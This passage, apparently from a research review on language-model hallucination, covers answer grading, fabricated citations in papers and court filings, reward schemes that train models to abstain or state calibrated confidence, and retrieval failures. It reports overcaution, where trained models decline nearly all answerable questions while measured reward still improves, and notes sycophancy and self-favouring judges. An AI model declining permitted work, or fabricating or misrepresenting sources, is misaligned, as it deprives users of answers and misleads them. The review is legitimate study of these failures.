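Grading even short factual answers involves many small decisions, as the instructions for AA-Omniscience show. A numerical answer has to match the reference to its last significant figure, but one worked example accepts 1.75 metres for a man whose height is 1.73. Another accepts 100.2 million when the reference is 100 million, while a third marks 28.1 million as only partially correct when the reference is 28 million. A software version given as "1.5" instead of "1.5.0" is graded as incorrect, and so counts as a hallucination under the formulas above, although the example describes the answer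 as correct but incomplete.

Hedged answers are also hard to score. In one example, a model is asked who first proposed a certain thought experiment in philosophy, and it replies that it doesn't know but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The correct answer is Ginet, but the grader has to mark the question as not attempted, so the model gets no credit for narrowing the answer down to two people. Kalai and colleagues, who sort responses only into right, wrong and abstained, say that future tests should find a way to score phrases like "I would guess".

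Jackson and colleagues tried several graders and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash because its grades agreed most closely with human grades. They ran the test ten times on a sample of models, and the net score barely changed. The result is therefore repeatable, but a grader that makes the same mistake every time would also give repeatable results.

Grading errors distort measured hallucination rates most, in relative terms, for models that rarely hallucinate. If a grader marks 2% of right answers wrong, a model that gets 65% right and has a true hallucination rate of 4% would appear to have a rate of about 7%. The same grading error would raise the rate of a model with Fable 5.2's results from 57% to about 60%. Small differences between models with low hallucination rates may therefore come from the grader.

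### Which weaknesses have lasted

Published findings about hallucination often describe models that few people still use. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated the set-ups behind 50 widely cited findings about language models. They used 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026, and fitted a trend to estimate how much of each original effect remained at the end of that period. They called a finding "expired" if a fifth or less of the effect remained.

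By this measure, 22 findings had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 had persisted and 3 had become stronger. One expired finding was Walters and Wilder's 2023 result that 55% of the works ChatGPT cited in short literature reviews didn't exist. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a reference, though some other models still did. Sharma and colleagues had found in 2023 that models tended to give up a correct answer when a user challenged it. That tendency had also largely disappeared.

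Other kinds of fabrication, such as hallucinations on specialist subjects and invented names of software packages, have declined less and still occur. This is roughly what one would expect if references appear many times in the training data and specialist facts only once or twice. Two of the effects that became stronger are a problem for anyone who uses approval as a reward. Models' praise now depends more on what the user prefers, and models acting as judges favour their own output more.

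Queen and Zou can show whether a particular effect persists under the original conditions, but they don't measure how often current models hallucinate overall. Famous tests may also be in the training data, so a weakness could disappear from the test sooner than from ordinary use. "Expired" describes a trend across models, so any one model may still have the problem.

### Fabrications in papers and court filings

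Tests can't show how many fabrications people fail to catch. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) looked for fabricated references among 111 million references from 2.5 million scientific papers. References that match no existing work rose sharply after language models came into wide use, with a conservative estimate of 146,932 in 2025. They were more common in papers whose wording suggested AI assistance, and in papers by small teams and early-career authors. Journals and preprint sites caught only a fraction of them.

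This is compatible with Queen and Zou's result. The papers from 2025 relied on older models, and even models that rarely invent references produce many fake ones when enough people use them. Yin's figure counts the fake references that remained after authors, editors and moderators had a chance to check, so it measures their failures as well as the models'.

Courts provide another record. In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, two New York lawyers filed a brief in 2023 that cited at least six decisions ChatGPT had made up. When the court questioned them, they handed in supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public list, *AI Hallucination Cases*, which contained 1,455 cases by 17 May 2026. It includes only cases where a court found or implied that someone had relied on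 hallucinated material, plus a few where AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

The list had about 712 decisions in late December 2025, nine-tenths of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The company Vaquill recorded 2,184 by 10 October 2026, of which 1,492 were American. That is about five new entries a day both before and after May, so the list has grown steadily in 2026.

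These numbers don't measure how often a model invents a case, because nobody knows how many filings used AI and contained no errors. They also depend on judges and opposing lawyers noticing the fakes, and decisions come later than the filings. Meanwhile, AI use has grown quickly. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. She adds that most of the decisions on Charlotin's list involve people representing themselves, who are less likely to have the training or databases to check a citation. As more people use AI, the count could keep rising even if each answer becomes less likely to contain an invented case.

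## Training a model to abstain or state its confidence

A scoring rule that penalises wrong answers can also be used to train a model. Researchers have used such rules to teach models to decline questions they would probably get wrong, or to state accurately how confident they are in each answer. Most of these methods reduce errors sharply, but the models usually give fewer right answers too, and a few training runs have produced models that decline almost everything.

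### Sorting questions by what the model has learned

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had a base model answer every question in a training set once and compared its answers with the reference answers. They then fine-tuned the model on all the reference answers, adding "I am sure" if the model had answered the question correctly and "I am unsure" if it had not. In a variant, a refusal replaces the reference answer wherever the model was wrong. Later researchers who compare their own methods with R-Tuning mostly use this variant.

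Zhang and colleagues tested models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters on short factual questions and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They ranked each model's answers from most to least confident and computed a score that reaches 100 when every right answer ranks above every wrong one. On MMLU subjects from the training set, the largest model scored 68.9 with their method and 51.9 with ordinary fine-tuning. On other MMLU subjects, it scored 77.4 and 67.4. The two smaller models gained at most 2.3 points over ordinary fine-tuning and did worse in two comparisons.

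R-Tuned models were also more accurate on the questions they answered, but a model can achieve that by answering only the easiest ones. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied the refusal variant to Qwen 2.5 7B, after sampling 256 answers to each training question to find the questions the model never got right. Across four tests, its wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 11.3% of all questions, but its right answers also fell, from 22.7% to 9.8%.

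The damage was much worse on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that the training didn't cover. After R-Tuning, the share of problems the model solved fell from 83.0% to 2.4%, and it declined to answer 91.3%. Refusal labels can't fully explain the drop, because ordinary fine-tuning on the same training questions also cut accuracy, to 16.3%. Training on short answers probably taught the model to stop writing out its working.

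### Ranking answers by factual accuracy

A refusal label applies to a whole question, so it doesn't suit a biography in which two claims out of thirty are false. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) ranked whole answers by accuracy. They sampled several answers to each prompt, split them into claims, and either checked the claims against Wikipedia or estimated how consistently the model repeated them when asked again. They then used the more accurate answer in each pair as the preferred one for DPO. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) also changed the supervised stage. For prompts that ask for facts, they used the base model's own answers as training examples, so that fine-tuning would not teach it to state facts it had never learned.

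These methods don't depend on a human rater noticing an error, but DPO learns from a fixed set of answers. When Wei and colleagues used DPO to train Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of questions that come with search results, the error rate was 43.7%, compared with 43.5% from prompting alone. Generating new pairs and repeating the training lowered the error rate to 29.5% after three rounds, but a fourth round raised it to 33.9%. CRAG's answers are short, so these results are only indirect evidence about ranking biographies.

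### Three rewards: right, abstain, wrong

TruthRL uses GRPO with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model is more than 50% confident. The expected reward for answering is −0.4 at 30% confidence and 0.4 at 70%, so the model should abstain in the first case and answer in the second. Under the usual right-or-wrong reward, answering would be better in both cases.

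Suppose a GRPO group has one right answer, two wrong ones and one abstention. The average reward is −0.25, so the abstention scores above average and becomes more probable. If the group instead has two right answers, one wrong one and one abstention, the average is 0.25 and the abstention becomes less probable. Training therefore favours abstaining when wrong answers outnumber right ones, which is consistent with the 50% threshold.

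Wei and colleagues trained two models on CRAG and tested them on CRAG and three other sets of factual questions, with and without retrieved documents in the prompt. The table gives the average percentages of right and wrong answers, and abstentions make up the rest.

| Model and setting | Before training (right / wrong) | Right-or-wrong reward | Three-way reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no documents | 32.1 / 53.1 | 36.7 / 63.3 | 31.0 / 20.5 |
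| Llama 3.1 8B, documents | 37.7 / 54.1 | 52.2 / 47.7 | 44.4 / 18.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, no documents | 22.7 / 61.4 | 28.6 / 70.6 | 18.6 / 12.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, documents | 38.6 / 46.5 | 47.9 / 50.1 | 37.6 / 14.6 |

The three-way reward cut wrong answers by more than 30 percentage points in every row. Compared with the untrained models, accuracy fell by at most about 4 points, and it rose for Llama with documents. But a developer who can run this training could also have used the right-or-wrong reward, which gives accuracy about 6 to 10 points higher than the three-way reward.

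A higher reward for abstaining raises the confidence above which a model does better to answer, from 25% at a reward of −0.5 to 75% at 0.5. On CRAG with documents, Llama abstained on 15.4% of questions with a reward of −0.5, 24.0% with 0, and 33.7% with 0.5, while its wrong answers fell from 26.9% to 19.4% and then 15.8%. Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is best, but they judge by right answers minus wrong ones, which is exactly what a reward of 0 optimises. By the same figures, a reward of 0.5 is best if a wrong answer subtracts more than about 1.7 times what a right one adds.

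The result also depends on how the answers are marked. When a simple rule-based checker replaced the language model that normally did the marking, the trained model got 3.6% of the questions wrong and essentially none right, and abstained on the rest. The checker presumably rejects many right answers because of their wording, so answering earns less reward on average than abstaining.

### Rewarding honest confidence

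Abstaining turns a degree of confidence into a yes-or-no decision. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead train a model to give an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. Their method, RLCR, uses the reward

$$\text{reward} = c - (q - c)^2$$

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared part is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

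$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero when *q* equals *p* and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model does best by reporting its actual chance of being right. If that chance is 70%, its expected reward is 0.49 for reporting 70% and 0.40 for reporting 100%. If the chance is 30%, its expected reward is 0.09 for reporting 30% and −0.27 for reporting 90%.

If the reward is one point for a correct answer minus the Brier score, a model that honestly reports its probability *p* of being right earns *p*² on average, so it does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. The Brier score alone would not ensure this. A model could give a deliberately absurd answer, report 0% confidence and lose nothing, while an honest answer at 70% confidence would lose 0.21 on average. The point for correctness makes the honest answer worth more. A logarithmic penalty could not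 replace the Brier score here, because an honest answer at 30% confidence would earn about −0.31 on average, while the absurd answer would earn 0.

Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen 2.5 7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the evidence was often incomplete. With the ordinary right-or-wrong reward, the model got 63.0% right, and its average gap between confidence and accuracy was 37 percentage points. With RLCR, it got 62.1% right and the gap was 3 points. On maths problems, RLCR reduced the gap from 26 points to 10, and accuracy was about 73% with both rewards.

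The improvement in calibration carried over only partly to unfamiliar questions. On six other datasets, the gap between the HotpotQA model's stated confidence and its accuracy averaged 21 points, compared with 46 after ordinary training. That is much better, but still too large to take its percentages at face value. The model could also report high confidence in several contradictory answers to the same question. For the maths model, adding an initial round of supervised fine-tuning on 500 worked examples of assessing uncertainty improved calibration on new subjects, but accuracy on them fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

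An application can withhold any answer whose confidence is too low, and it can use a stricter cut-off for drug doses than for film trivia without retraining the model. Wei and colleagues object that a model that always answers will still produce falsehoods when it lacks the facts, however well calibrated it is. This is true of the model's raw output, before the application filters it.

### When a model learns to decline everything

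In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained IBM's Granite 3.3 2B on medical exam questions with several different rewards for answering "I don't know". The model abstained on 7% of the questions with a reward of −0.25, 78% with a reward of 0, and 100% with a reward of 0.3. Qwen 3 4B abstained on only 41% at the highest reward. The test had only about 100 questions, but sampling error is unlikely to explain a 100% abstention rate.

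Gao and colleagues, who developed KARL, saw the same thing with TruthRL's reward on Natural Questions. Early in training, many groups contained only wrong answers and abstentions, and every such group pushed the model towards abstaining. In the run with the smallest batches, the model soon abstained on every question. Every answer in a group then received the same reward, so the model stopped learning.

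Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, offer an explanation of why a model would also give up questions it can answer. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on a quarter of the questions and 10% of the time on the others. With the three-way reward, it averages 0.9 per answer on the easy quarter and −0.8 on the rest. Answering everything gives an average reward of −0.375, and declining everything gives 0. The ideal policy answers only the easy questions and averages 0.225. But if the same parameters influence the decision to answer on all questions, the quickest way to raise the reward is to make abstaining more likely on every question. The average reward then rises towards zero, so training appears to be going well even as the model stops answering.

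The KL penalty fails to pull the model back in this case. If *a* is the probability of answering, the reward's push on the choice between answering and abstaining is proportional to *a*(1 − *a*), which is 0.25 when *a* is 50% and about 0.001 when *a* is 0.1%. Che and colleagues prove that the KL penalty's pull on this choice contains the same factor, so both effects are close to zero by the time the model has almost stopped answering.

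One of their conditions for collapse is that answering every question earns less on average than abstaining. Jha and colleagues' results fit this well. Before training, Granite got 46.8% of the questions right, so answering them all would earn about −0.06 per question, slightly less than the 0 for abstaining. Qwen got 67.5% right, so answering them all would earn 0.35 per question, just above its highest abstention reward of 0.3.

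Che and colleagues show that discarding groups in which every answer abstained and sampling new ones doesn't help, since the remaining groups push the model in the same direction as before. Raising the penalty for errors to make the model more careful can also fail, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which can cancel the size of the penalty. When seven of the eight answers in a group abstain, the other answer gets an advantage of 2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the penalty is 1 point or 9.

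The researchers tested the theory on Qwen 2.5 1.5B with trivia questions. The model's first token committed it to answering or declining. On 500 questions that it could answer, the median probability of answering fell from 100% to under 1% within ten training steps. When forced to answer, it still got 94–97% of them right. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, and the model kept answering. In a 7-billion-parameter version, the probability of answering also collapsed within ten steps and began to recover only after about 6,000.

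Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The model must answer every question and report its confidence, as in RLCR, and the developer applies a confidence threshold only at deployment. Every confidence report receives a Brier score, so the model cannot lose the training signal by abstaining. They also recommend giving correctness more weight than the Brier score. With RLCR's equal weights, a model that accurately reports its probability *p* of being correct has an expected reward of *p*². This barely changes when *p* is close to zero, so the model gains little from getting slightly better at a hard question. Doubling the weight on correctness makes the expected reward *p*² + *p*, which grows roughly in proportion to *p* near zero.

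With this method, the small model would answer about 80% of answerable questions in use, up from 47%, and its accuracy also rose. However, the researchers used a separately trained component to read the model's confidence from its internal activity, and did not test the method on confidence that the model writes in its answer. They also chose the mixture of questions to meet the conditions for collapse. TruthRL's main runs may have avoided collapse partly because Llama, when given documents, already got more CRAG questions right than wrong.

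### Adapting the reward to the question

KARL keeps abstention in training but varies its reward by question. If any answer in a GRPO group is right, right answers earn 1, while wrong answers and abstentions earn −1. If none is right, abstentions earn 1 and wrong answers earn −1. To avoid early collapse, a first stage uses the plain right-or-wrong reward for half of the questions. When Gao and colleagues used that reward for all of them, the model stopped abstaining entirely and never resumed, because it produced no abstentions to reinforce.

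They trained the same two models on 19,200 questions from Natural Questions. The table gives the percentages of new questions from the same set that the models answered correctly, abstained on and answered incorrectly.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B (right / abstained / wrong) | Qwen 2.5 7B (right / abstained / wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 / 6.0 / 55.3 | 23.0 / 32.5 / 44.5 |
| R-Tuning, refusal variant | 24.8 / 56.8 / 18.4 | 9.3 / 87.4 / 3.3 |
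| TruthRL's reward | 34.9 / 53.6 / 11.5 | 11.9 / 83.0 / 5.1 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 40.6 / 16.7 | 26.3 / 49.5 / 24.2 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3 / 0.0 / 43.7 | 37.0 / 0.0 / 63.0 |

KARL gave more right answers than the other methods that teach abstention, but also more wrong answers than TruthRL's reward. Gao and colleagues rank it first for both Llama and Qwen using a reliability score that penalises heavy abstention. If wrong answers are subtracted from right ones, KARL leads for Llama, at 26.0 against 23.4 for TruthRL's reward, but trails for Qwen, at 2.1 against 6.8. For both models, its share of right answers was more than 10 points lower than with the right-or-wrong reward.

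Under KARL's rule, one lucky guess marks a question as answerable, and abstaining on it then earns no more than a wrong answer. This rewards guessing on questions that the model gets right only occasionally.

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the share of right answers more gradually. It starts from TruthRL's rewards and adds 1 − 2*p̂* to the advantage of each abstention, where *p̂* is the share of the group's attempted answers that were right. If one of six attempts is right, abstentions gain 0.67, and if five are right, they lose 0.67. The adjustment is zero at 50%, so it keeps TruthRL's threshold while strengthening the incentive to abstain below it and to answer above it. Pan and colleagues adjust the advantage because changing the reward would also shift the group's average and weaken the signal for right answers. Accuracy fell by 0.76 points when they tried changing the reward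 instead.

The evidence for TIAR is thin. Pan and colleagues report that it achieves the best abstention scores in five of six categories of AbstentionBench, a collection of questions that a model should often decline. But in their detailed results, which cover one dataset per category, it leads outright in one category with Llama 3.1 8B and in two with Qwen 3 8B. It beat TruthRL's reward on 17 of 31 datasets. Each result comes from a single training run, and the model that graded the answers agreed with human annotators only 82.3% of the time.

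Abstain-R1, from Liang and colleagues, trains a model to decline questions that nobody could answer as written, such as one that defines a number *x* and asks for *x*² + *y* without defining *y*. Declining such a question earns a reward of 0.3. Correctly explaining what is missing earns another 0.7 and makes the refusal much more useful to the person asking. On answerable questions, a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and "I don't know" −1. Because a wrong answer scores higher than an honest "I don't know", this reward teaches a model to spot flawed questions but not gaps in its own knowledge.

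Liang and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B this way, after supervised fine-tuning on 4,600 examples. The share of unanswerable test questions it declined rose from 9.4% to 68.1%, and it explained the problem correctly on 55.1%. Putting five examples in the original model's prompt raised these figures to 59.2% and 44.4%. Accuracy on answerable questions rose from 48.8% to 57.2% with training, but reached 67.5% when the researchers left out the unanswerable questions.

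The penalty for needless refusals reduced the share of answerable questions the model declined from 36.2% to 20.4%. That is still about one in five, slightly more than the original model's 18.8%.

### New subjects, long answers and reference answers

A model that has learned to abstain doesn't always do so sensibly on new material. In Gao and colleagues' tests on biomedical questions, which the training hadn't covered, TruthRL's reward lowered Llama's accuracy from 55.8% to 39.0%, while KARL raised it slightly to 57.7%. On a set of varied reasoning problems, the model trained with TruthRL's reward abstained 28.1% of the time and its accuracy fell from 64.3% to 53.4%, while KARL lowered accuracy by about 2 points. R-Tuning did worst when the question format changed. On multiple-choice science questions, Llama's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 10.3%, and it declined to answer most of the rest.

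Reinforcement learning may also fail to teach a model to abstain because the model rarely abstains to begin with. Granite declined only 0.03% of a set of open-ended maths problems, and Jha and colleagues' reward didn't change this. When they added supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, with "I don't know" as the label for a random 30% of the questions, it declined 39%. Wrong answers fell from 54% to 26%, and right answers from 46% to 35%. Using that label for questions the model had got wrong, instead of random ones, worked less well, though Kang and colleagues' experiments would suggest the opposite. Jha and colleagues think this was because the model was then already refusing about 60% of the time before reinforcement learning began.

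All these rewards require checking whether an answer is right, usually against a reference answer. If the reference is wrong or out of date, training will push the model to express doubt about a fact it has learned correctly. Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid this by sampling ten answers to each question and labelling the half of the questions with the most varied answers as unsure. This generally worked slightly better than comparing answers with references. But it can't detect an error that the model repeats every time, and the cutoff of half is arbitrary.

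Long answers are the largest gap, and Gao and colleagues concede that rewards with only three outcomes don't suit long answers. If a model is asked for a biography and lacks one date, it should leave out the date or mark it as uncertain and write the rest, rather than decline the whole request. Rewarding that behavior would require judging each claim, and most biographies have no reference answers to judge against.

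## Grounding answers in retrieved sources

In retrieval, a program searches the web or a collection of documents and places what it finds in the model's prompt. This can often supply a fact that the model would otherwise guess or decline to give. Retrieval is most useful for facts that appear only once in the training data, which models learn least well during pretraining. If a single obituary records someone's birthday, that is enough, provided the search finds it.

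Lewis, Perez and colleagues named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), and most people now call it RAG. They connected a language model to a search over Wikipedia passages and trained the two together. Many later systems pass search results to a model that is already trained.

### From a question to a cited answer

Suppose a user discussing SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, with a chatbot asks, "Do its answers ever go out of date?" Searching for those words would return nothing useful because they don't mention SimpleQA. The model therefore writes a fuller query, such as "SimpleQA reference answers change over time".

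A keyword search looks for passages that share words with the query. A similarity search can also find passages that express the same idea in other words. An embedding model turns every passage in the collection into a vector, a list of numbers, and does the same to the query. The program then compares the query's vector **q** with each passage's vector **d**, often by their cosine similarity:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\mathbf{q} \cdot \mathbf{d}}{\|\mathbf{q}\| \, \|\mathbf{d}\|}$$

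Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. If the query is (0.8, 0.6) and a passage is (0.6, 0.8), both have length 1 and their similarity is 0.48 + 0.48, or 0.96. A second passage, (−0.6, 0.8), has a similarity of zero to the query. The program returns the passages with the highest scores.

A high score means that a passage is about the same subject as the question, but the passage may not answer the question or be true. A sentence stating that the answers should change over time would probably score almost as high as one stating that they should not.

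The best result here is the paper that introduced SimpleQA, which requires that "reference answers should not change over time". The program puts this passage in the prompt, along with the paper's title, the user's question and an instruction to cite sources. The model answers that the questions were chosen to avoid this problem, and cites the paper.

The retrieved passage becomes part of the prompt *x* in the formula for the probability of an answer. Adding it makes a supported answer more probable but doesn't rule out an unsupported one. In many systems the model also generates the citation token by token, so the citation can be wrong too.

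A system that searches only once depends heavily on its first query. A model that can search more than once reads the results, decides whether they are sufficient, and writes a better query if they aren't. It can also answer questions in stages, for example by finding who directed a film and then searching for that person's birthplace.

The search method still matters. Wizwand's *Web-based Question Answering on BrowseComp-plus* collects results from a test of hard research questions. GPT-5 got 57.6% right with a keyword method called BM25 and 71.7% with a similarity-based method, making about 22 or 23 searches in both cases. With a third search tool, it got 78.4% right but made about 45 searches.

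A model that chooses when to search must detect when a search is needed. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models with short questions about invented artworks and papers, and about real but obscure ones. The models abstained more often on the invented items and struggled more with the obscure ones. A search would help most with the obscure items, but a model is also more likely to guess about them.

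### Human feedback on sourced answers

OpenAI combined web search with human feedback in *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021). The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on recordings of people using a simple text-based browser, so that it learned to search, open pages and save quotations. After browsing, the model wrote an answer that cited the quotations it had saved.

People compared pairs of WebGPT's answers, and their choices were used to train a reward model. The best version generated many answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest.

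The quotations let raters who were unfamiliar with a subject check whether the quoted text supported the answer. This partly addresses one of the main weaknesses of ordinary preference data. However, the model chose the quotations, so it could gain approval by quoting a persuasive page that was wrong or leaving out a page that contradicted the answer.

### How retrieval fails

A search may find nothing relevant, and the model may answer anyway. Earn Honest Dollar's *Calling the AI bluff* tested this in September 2026 with pairs of web pages. One page in each pair contained a particular detail, such as a product's current price, and the other left it out. Both included a decoy, such as "Was $493.00". When asked for the missing detail, 16 models supplied a value 70.7% of the time. Telling them not to guess and to leave a field empty if its value wasn't on the page reduced this to 20.2%.

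The instruction made a large difference for nearly every model, but each model was tested only once. The published scores cover only the pages without the detail, so they don't show whether the instruction made models overlook details that were there. In *HALC-Bench*, Dilmegani tested a similar weakness by asking for figures that a long document didn't contain. GPT-5.5 scored 98.1% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 81.4%, so recent models still differ a good deal on this problem.

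A search may also return a source that is wrong or out of date. Someone who asks how a model scores on AA-Omniscience might get the original 2025 results, which aren't comparable with scores on the October 2026 version. The answer would match its source and cite it correctly but still mislead the user. The same can happen in law when a model finds a decision that a later court has overturned.

A model can have the right page in its prompt and still misread it. One of the decoys in the paired pages was the line "Fact-checked by Omar Tamm". A model that names Tamm as the article's author has taken a real name from the right document but given it the wrong role.

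A model's knowledge from pretraining can also override the passage. If a company changed its chief executive last week, the model may have seen the old name thousands of times and the new one only in the prompt. *We Called a Real Release a Hallucination* (Churchill, 2026) describes a related case. An AI news filter correctly reported that Anthropic had published a standard for AI agents that operate laboratory equipment. The next stage of review flagged the item as probably invented because it seemed unlike Anthropic, and only opening the announcement corrected the mistake. This is a single anecdote, and the reviewer had seen only a summary, but it shows why unfamiliarity is a poor reason to reject a source.

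Finally, a model can cite a real source that doesn't support its claim. In an example from Fan and colleagues, a model writes that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cites the SimpleQA paper. The citation details are right, but the paper requires questions whose answers don't change over time. This kind of error is easy to miss because a reader who looks up the title will find the paper.

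### HalluHard: checking the citations

Fan and colleagues built HalluHard largely to detect such errors. It has 950 starting questions, with 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second language model asks two follow-up questions, each after reading the previous answer, so every conversation has three answers. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

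To save money, the researchers used 100 of the starting questions in each of the first three areas and all 200 on programming. They extracted separate claims from the answers and sampled five per answer, for up to 1,500 claims in each area. An automated judge ran up to five rounds of searches for each cited source and could open full web pages and PDFs. A claim counted as a hallucination if the judge decided that the source did not exist as described or did not support the claim. For programming, the judge looked for invented packages, functions and arguments, and failed the whole answer if it found one.

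The table gives hallucination rates by this definition, as percentages, for the two models that the researchers tested both with and without web search.

| Area | GPT-5.2 Thinking (without → with search) | Claude Opus 4.5 (without → with search) |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5 → 35.6 | 44.8 → 33.0 |
| Research | 75.3 → 52.6 | 84.0 → 29.6 |
| Medicine | 74.0 → 48.8 | 85.6 → 29.2 |
| Programming | 32.2 → 15.8 | 25.7 → 29.0 |
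| Average | 53.8 → 38.2 | 60.0 → 30.2 |

Search clearly helped both models overall. The hallucination rate rose slightly for GPT-5.2 on law and for Opus 4.5 on programming, but with these sample sizes, differences of two or three points could easily be due to chance. HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard* describes both models as hallucinating about 30% of the time with search. That is right for Opus 4.5 but too low for GPT-5.2, whose average in the paper is 38.2%. The results don't show whether search helps other models, because the judge couldn't open the links that Gemini's search returned and the open models had no built-in search.

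On the research questions, search cut the share of claims with a faulty reference from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5. Subtracting these figures from the total hallucination rates gives the share of claims that cited a real source but misrepresented its contents. This share fell from about 45% to 23% for Opus 4.5 but hardly changed for GPT-5.2, going from about 47% to 46%. With search, GPT-5.2 therefore cited far fewer nonexistent papers but was not noticeably more accurate about real ones.

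Fan and colleagues suggest this is partly because the models couldn't open PDFs directly from search results, and many papers are mainly available as PDFs. GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, while Opus 4.5 cited more encyclopedic pages, which it could read in full. So some of Opus 4.5's advantage may come from choosing sources that are easier to read, which are not always the best evidence for a research question.

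These rates are much higher than some developers' figures. An OpenAI chart shows rates between 0.6% and 5.7% for five of the company's 2025 models with browsing, on FActScore and LongFact, which both check long answers claim by claim. The questions in those tests are mostly about well-documented subjects, while HalluHard's require detail on narrower ones. HalluHard also counts a true claim as a hallucination if the cited source doesn't support it, so the share of claims that are false could be lower than its 30% rate.

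The judge also makes mistakes. On about 120 claims that two postgraduates also checked, it matched their agreed verdict 97.0% of the time on whether the reference was right, but 87.9% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. It downloads whole documents but bases its final decision on about 1,500 words selected by a similarity search. If the search misses the relevant paragraph, the judge may reject a claim that the source supports.

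Follow-up questions made citations worse. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer appeared again later in the conversation, because earlier answers are part of the prompt and a mistake in them acts much like a bad retrieved document. In programming, the rate fell in later turns, probably because the requests became narrower.

### Legal research tools

Companies that sell legal databases adopted retrieval early, and some advertised it as a way to avoid invented cases. Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025). The products did better than GPT-4 without retrieval, but they still hallucinated on a substantial share of questions. The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it got the law wrong or cited a source that didn't support it.

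The test dates from 2024, so it is now mainly of historical interest, but it is still a useful example of a product with good sources giving unsupported answers. HalluHard reused 200 of the test's questions but tried them only on general-purpose models. Its results suggest that legal citations were still difficult at the end of 2025, but they don't show whether the specialist products had improved.

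### Learning to decline when the evidence is weak

A model with poor search results should say that it can't answer from them. *CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to do this with GRPO. Each question came with five Wikipedia passages, and the model couldn't search for more.

CalibraRL changes the three-way reward in two ways. It lowers the reward when confidence doesn't match the result. With *c* as the average probability the model gave to the tokens of its answer,

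$$\text{right: } 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(1-c)^2 \qquad \text{wrong: } -1 - \tfrac{1}{2}c^2$$

A wrong answer at 90% confidence therefore earns about −1.4, and one at 20% confidence earns about −1.02.

The reward for abstaining depends on how the model's other attempts at the same question turned out. The method starts by treating every success rate as equally likely, then updates on the right and wrong answers among those attempts. The reward is *q* − 0.5, where *q* is the resulting probability that the model's true success rate is below 50%. With one right answer and three wrong ones, *q* is 81% and the reward is 0.31. With three right and one wrong, the reward is −0.31. If the model abstains on every attempt, the reward is zero.

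The table gives average results over three sets of questions, worked out from the paper's scores, as percentages of all questions.

| Method | Llama 3 8B (right / abstained / wrong) | Qwen 2.5 7B (right / abstained / wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 32.9 / 36.5 / 30.7 | 39.4 / 25.4 / 35.3 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 53.8 / 0.1 / 46.1 | 55.3 / 0.0 / 44.7 |
| Three-way reward | 42.2 / 37.5 / 20.3 | 38.3 / 38.8 / 22.9 |
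| CalibraRL | 36.0 / 49.8 / 14.2 | 40.0 / 40.8 / 19.2 |

For Qwen, CalibraRL gave slightly more right answers than the three-way reward and fewer wrong ones. For Llama, it removed about one right answer for every wrong one, so its net score, right minus wrong, is almost the same as with the three-way reward. Its benefit for Llama therefore depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than an unanswered question.

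The adaptive reward for abstaining may not matter much. When the researchers replaced it with a constant zero and kept the confidence penalty, the average net score fell by only 0.2 points for Llama and 0.6 for Qwen.

CalibraRL also doesn't check whether the passages contain the answer, only how often the model succeeds when it has them. The reward therefore encourages the model to answer when the passages are irrelevant but it learned the fact in pretraining, and to abstain when the passages are adequate but it keeps misreading them. That is sensible if the aim is to reduce errors, but it doesn't teach the model to base its answers on the evidence. A more direct approach would train on pairs like the web pages with and without a price, and reward the model for answering only when the detail is there. A separate check after the answer is written could also catch some unsupported claims.

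### Cost, and questions that no source can settle

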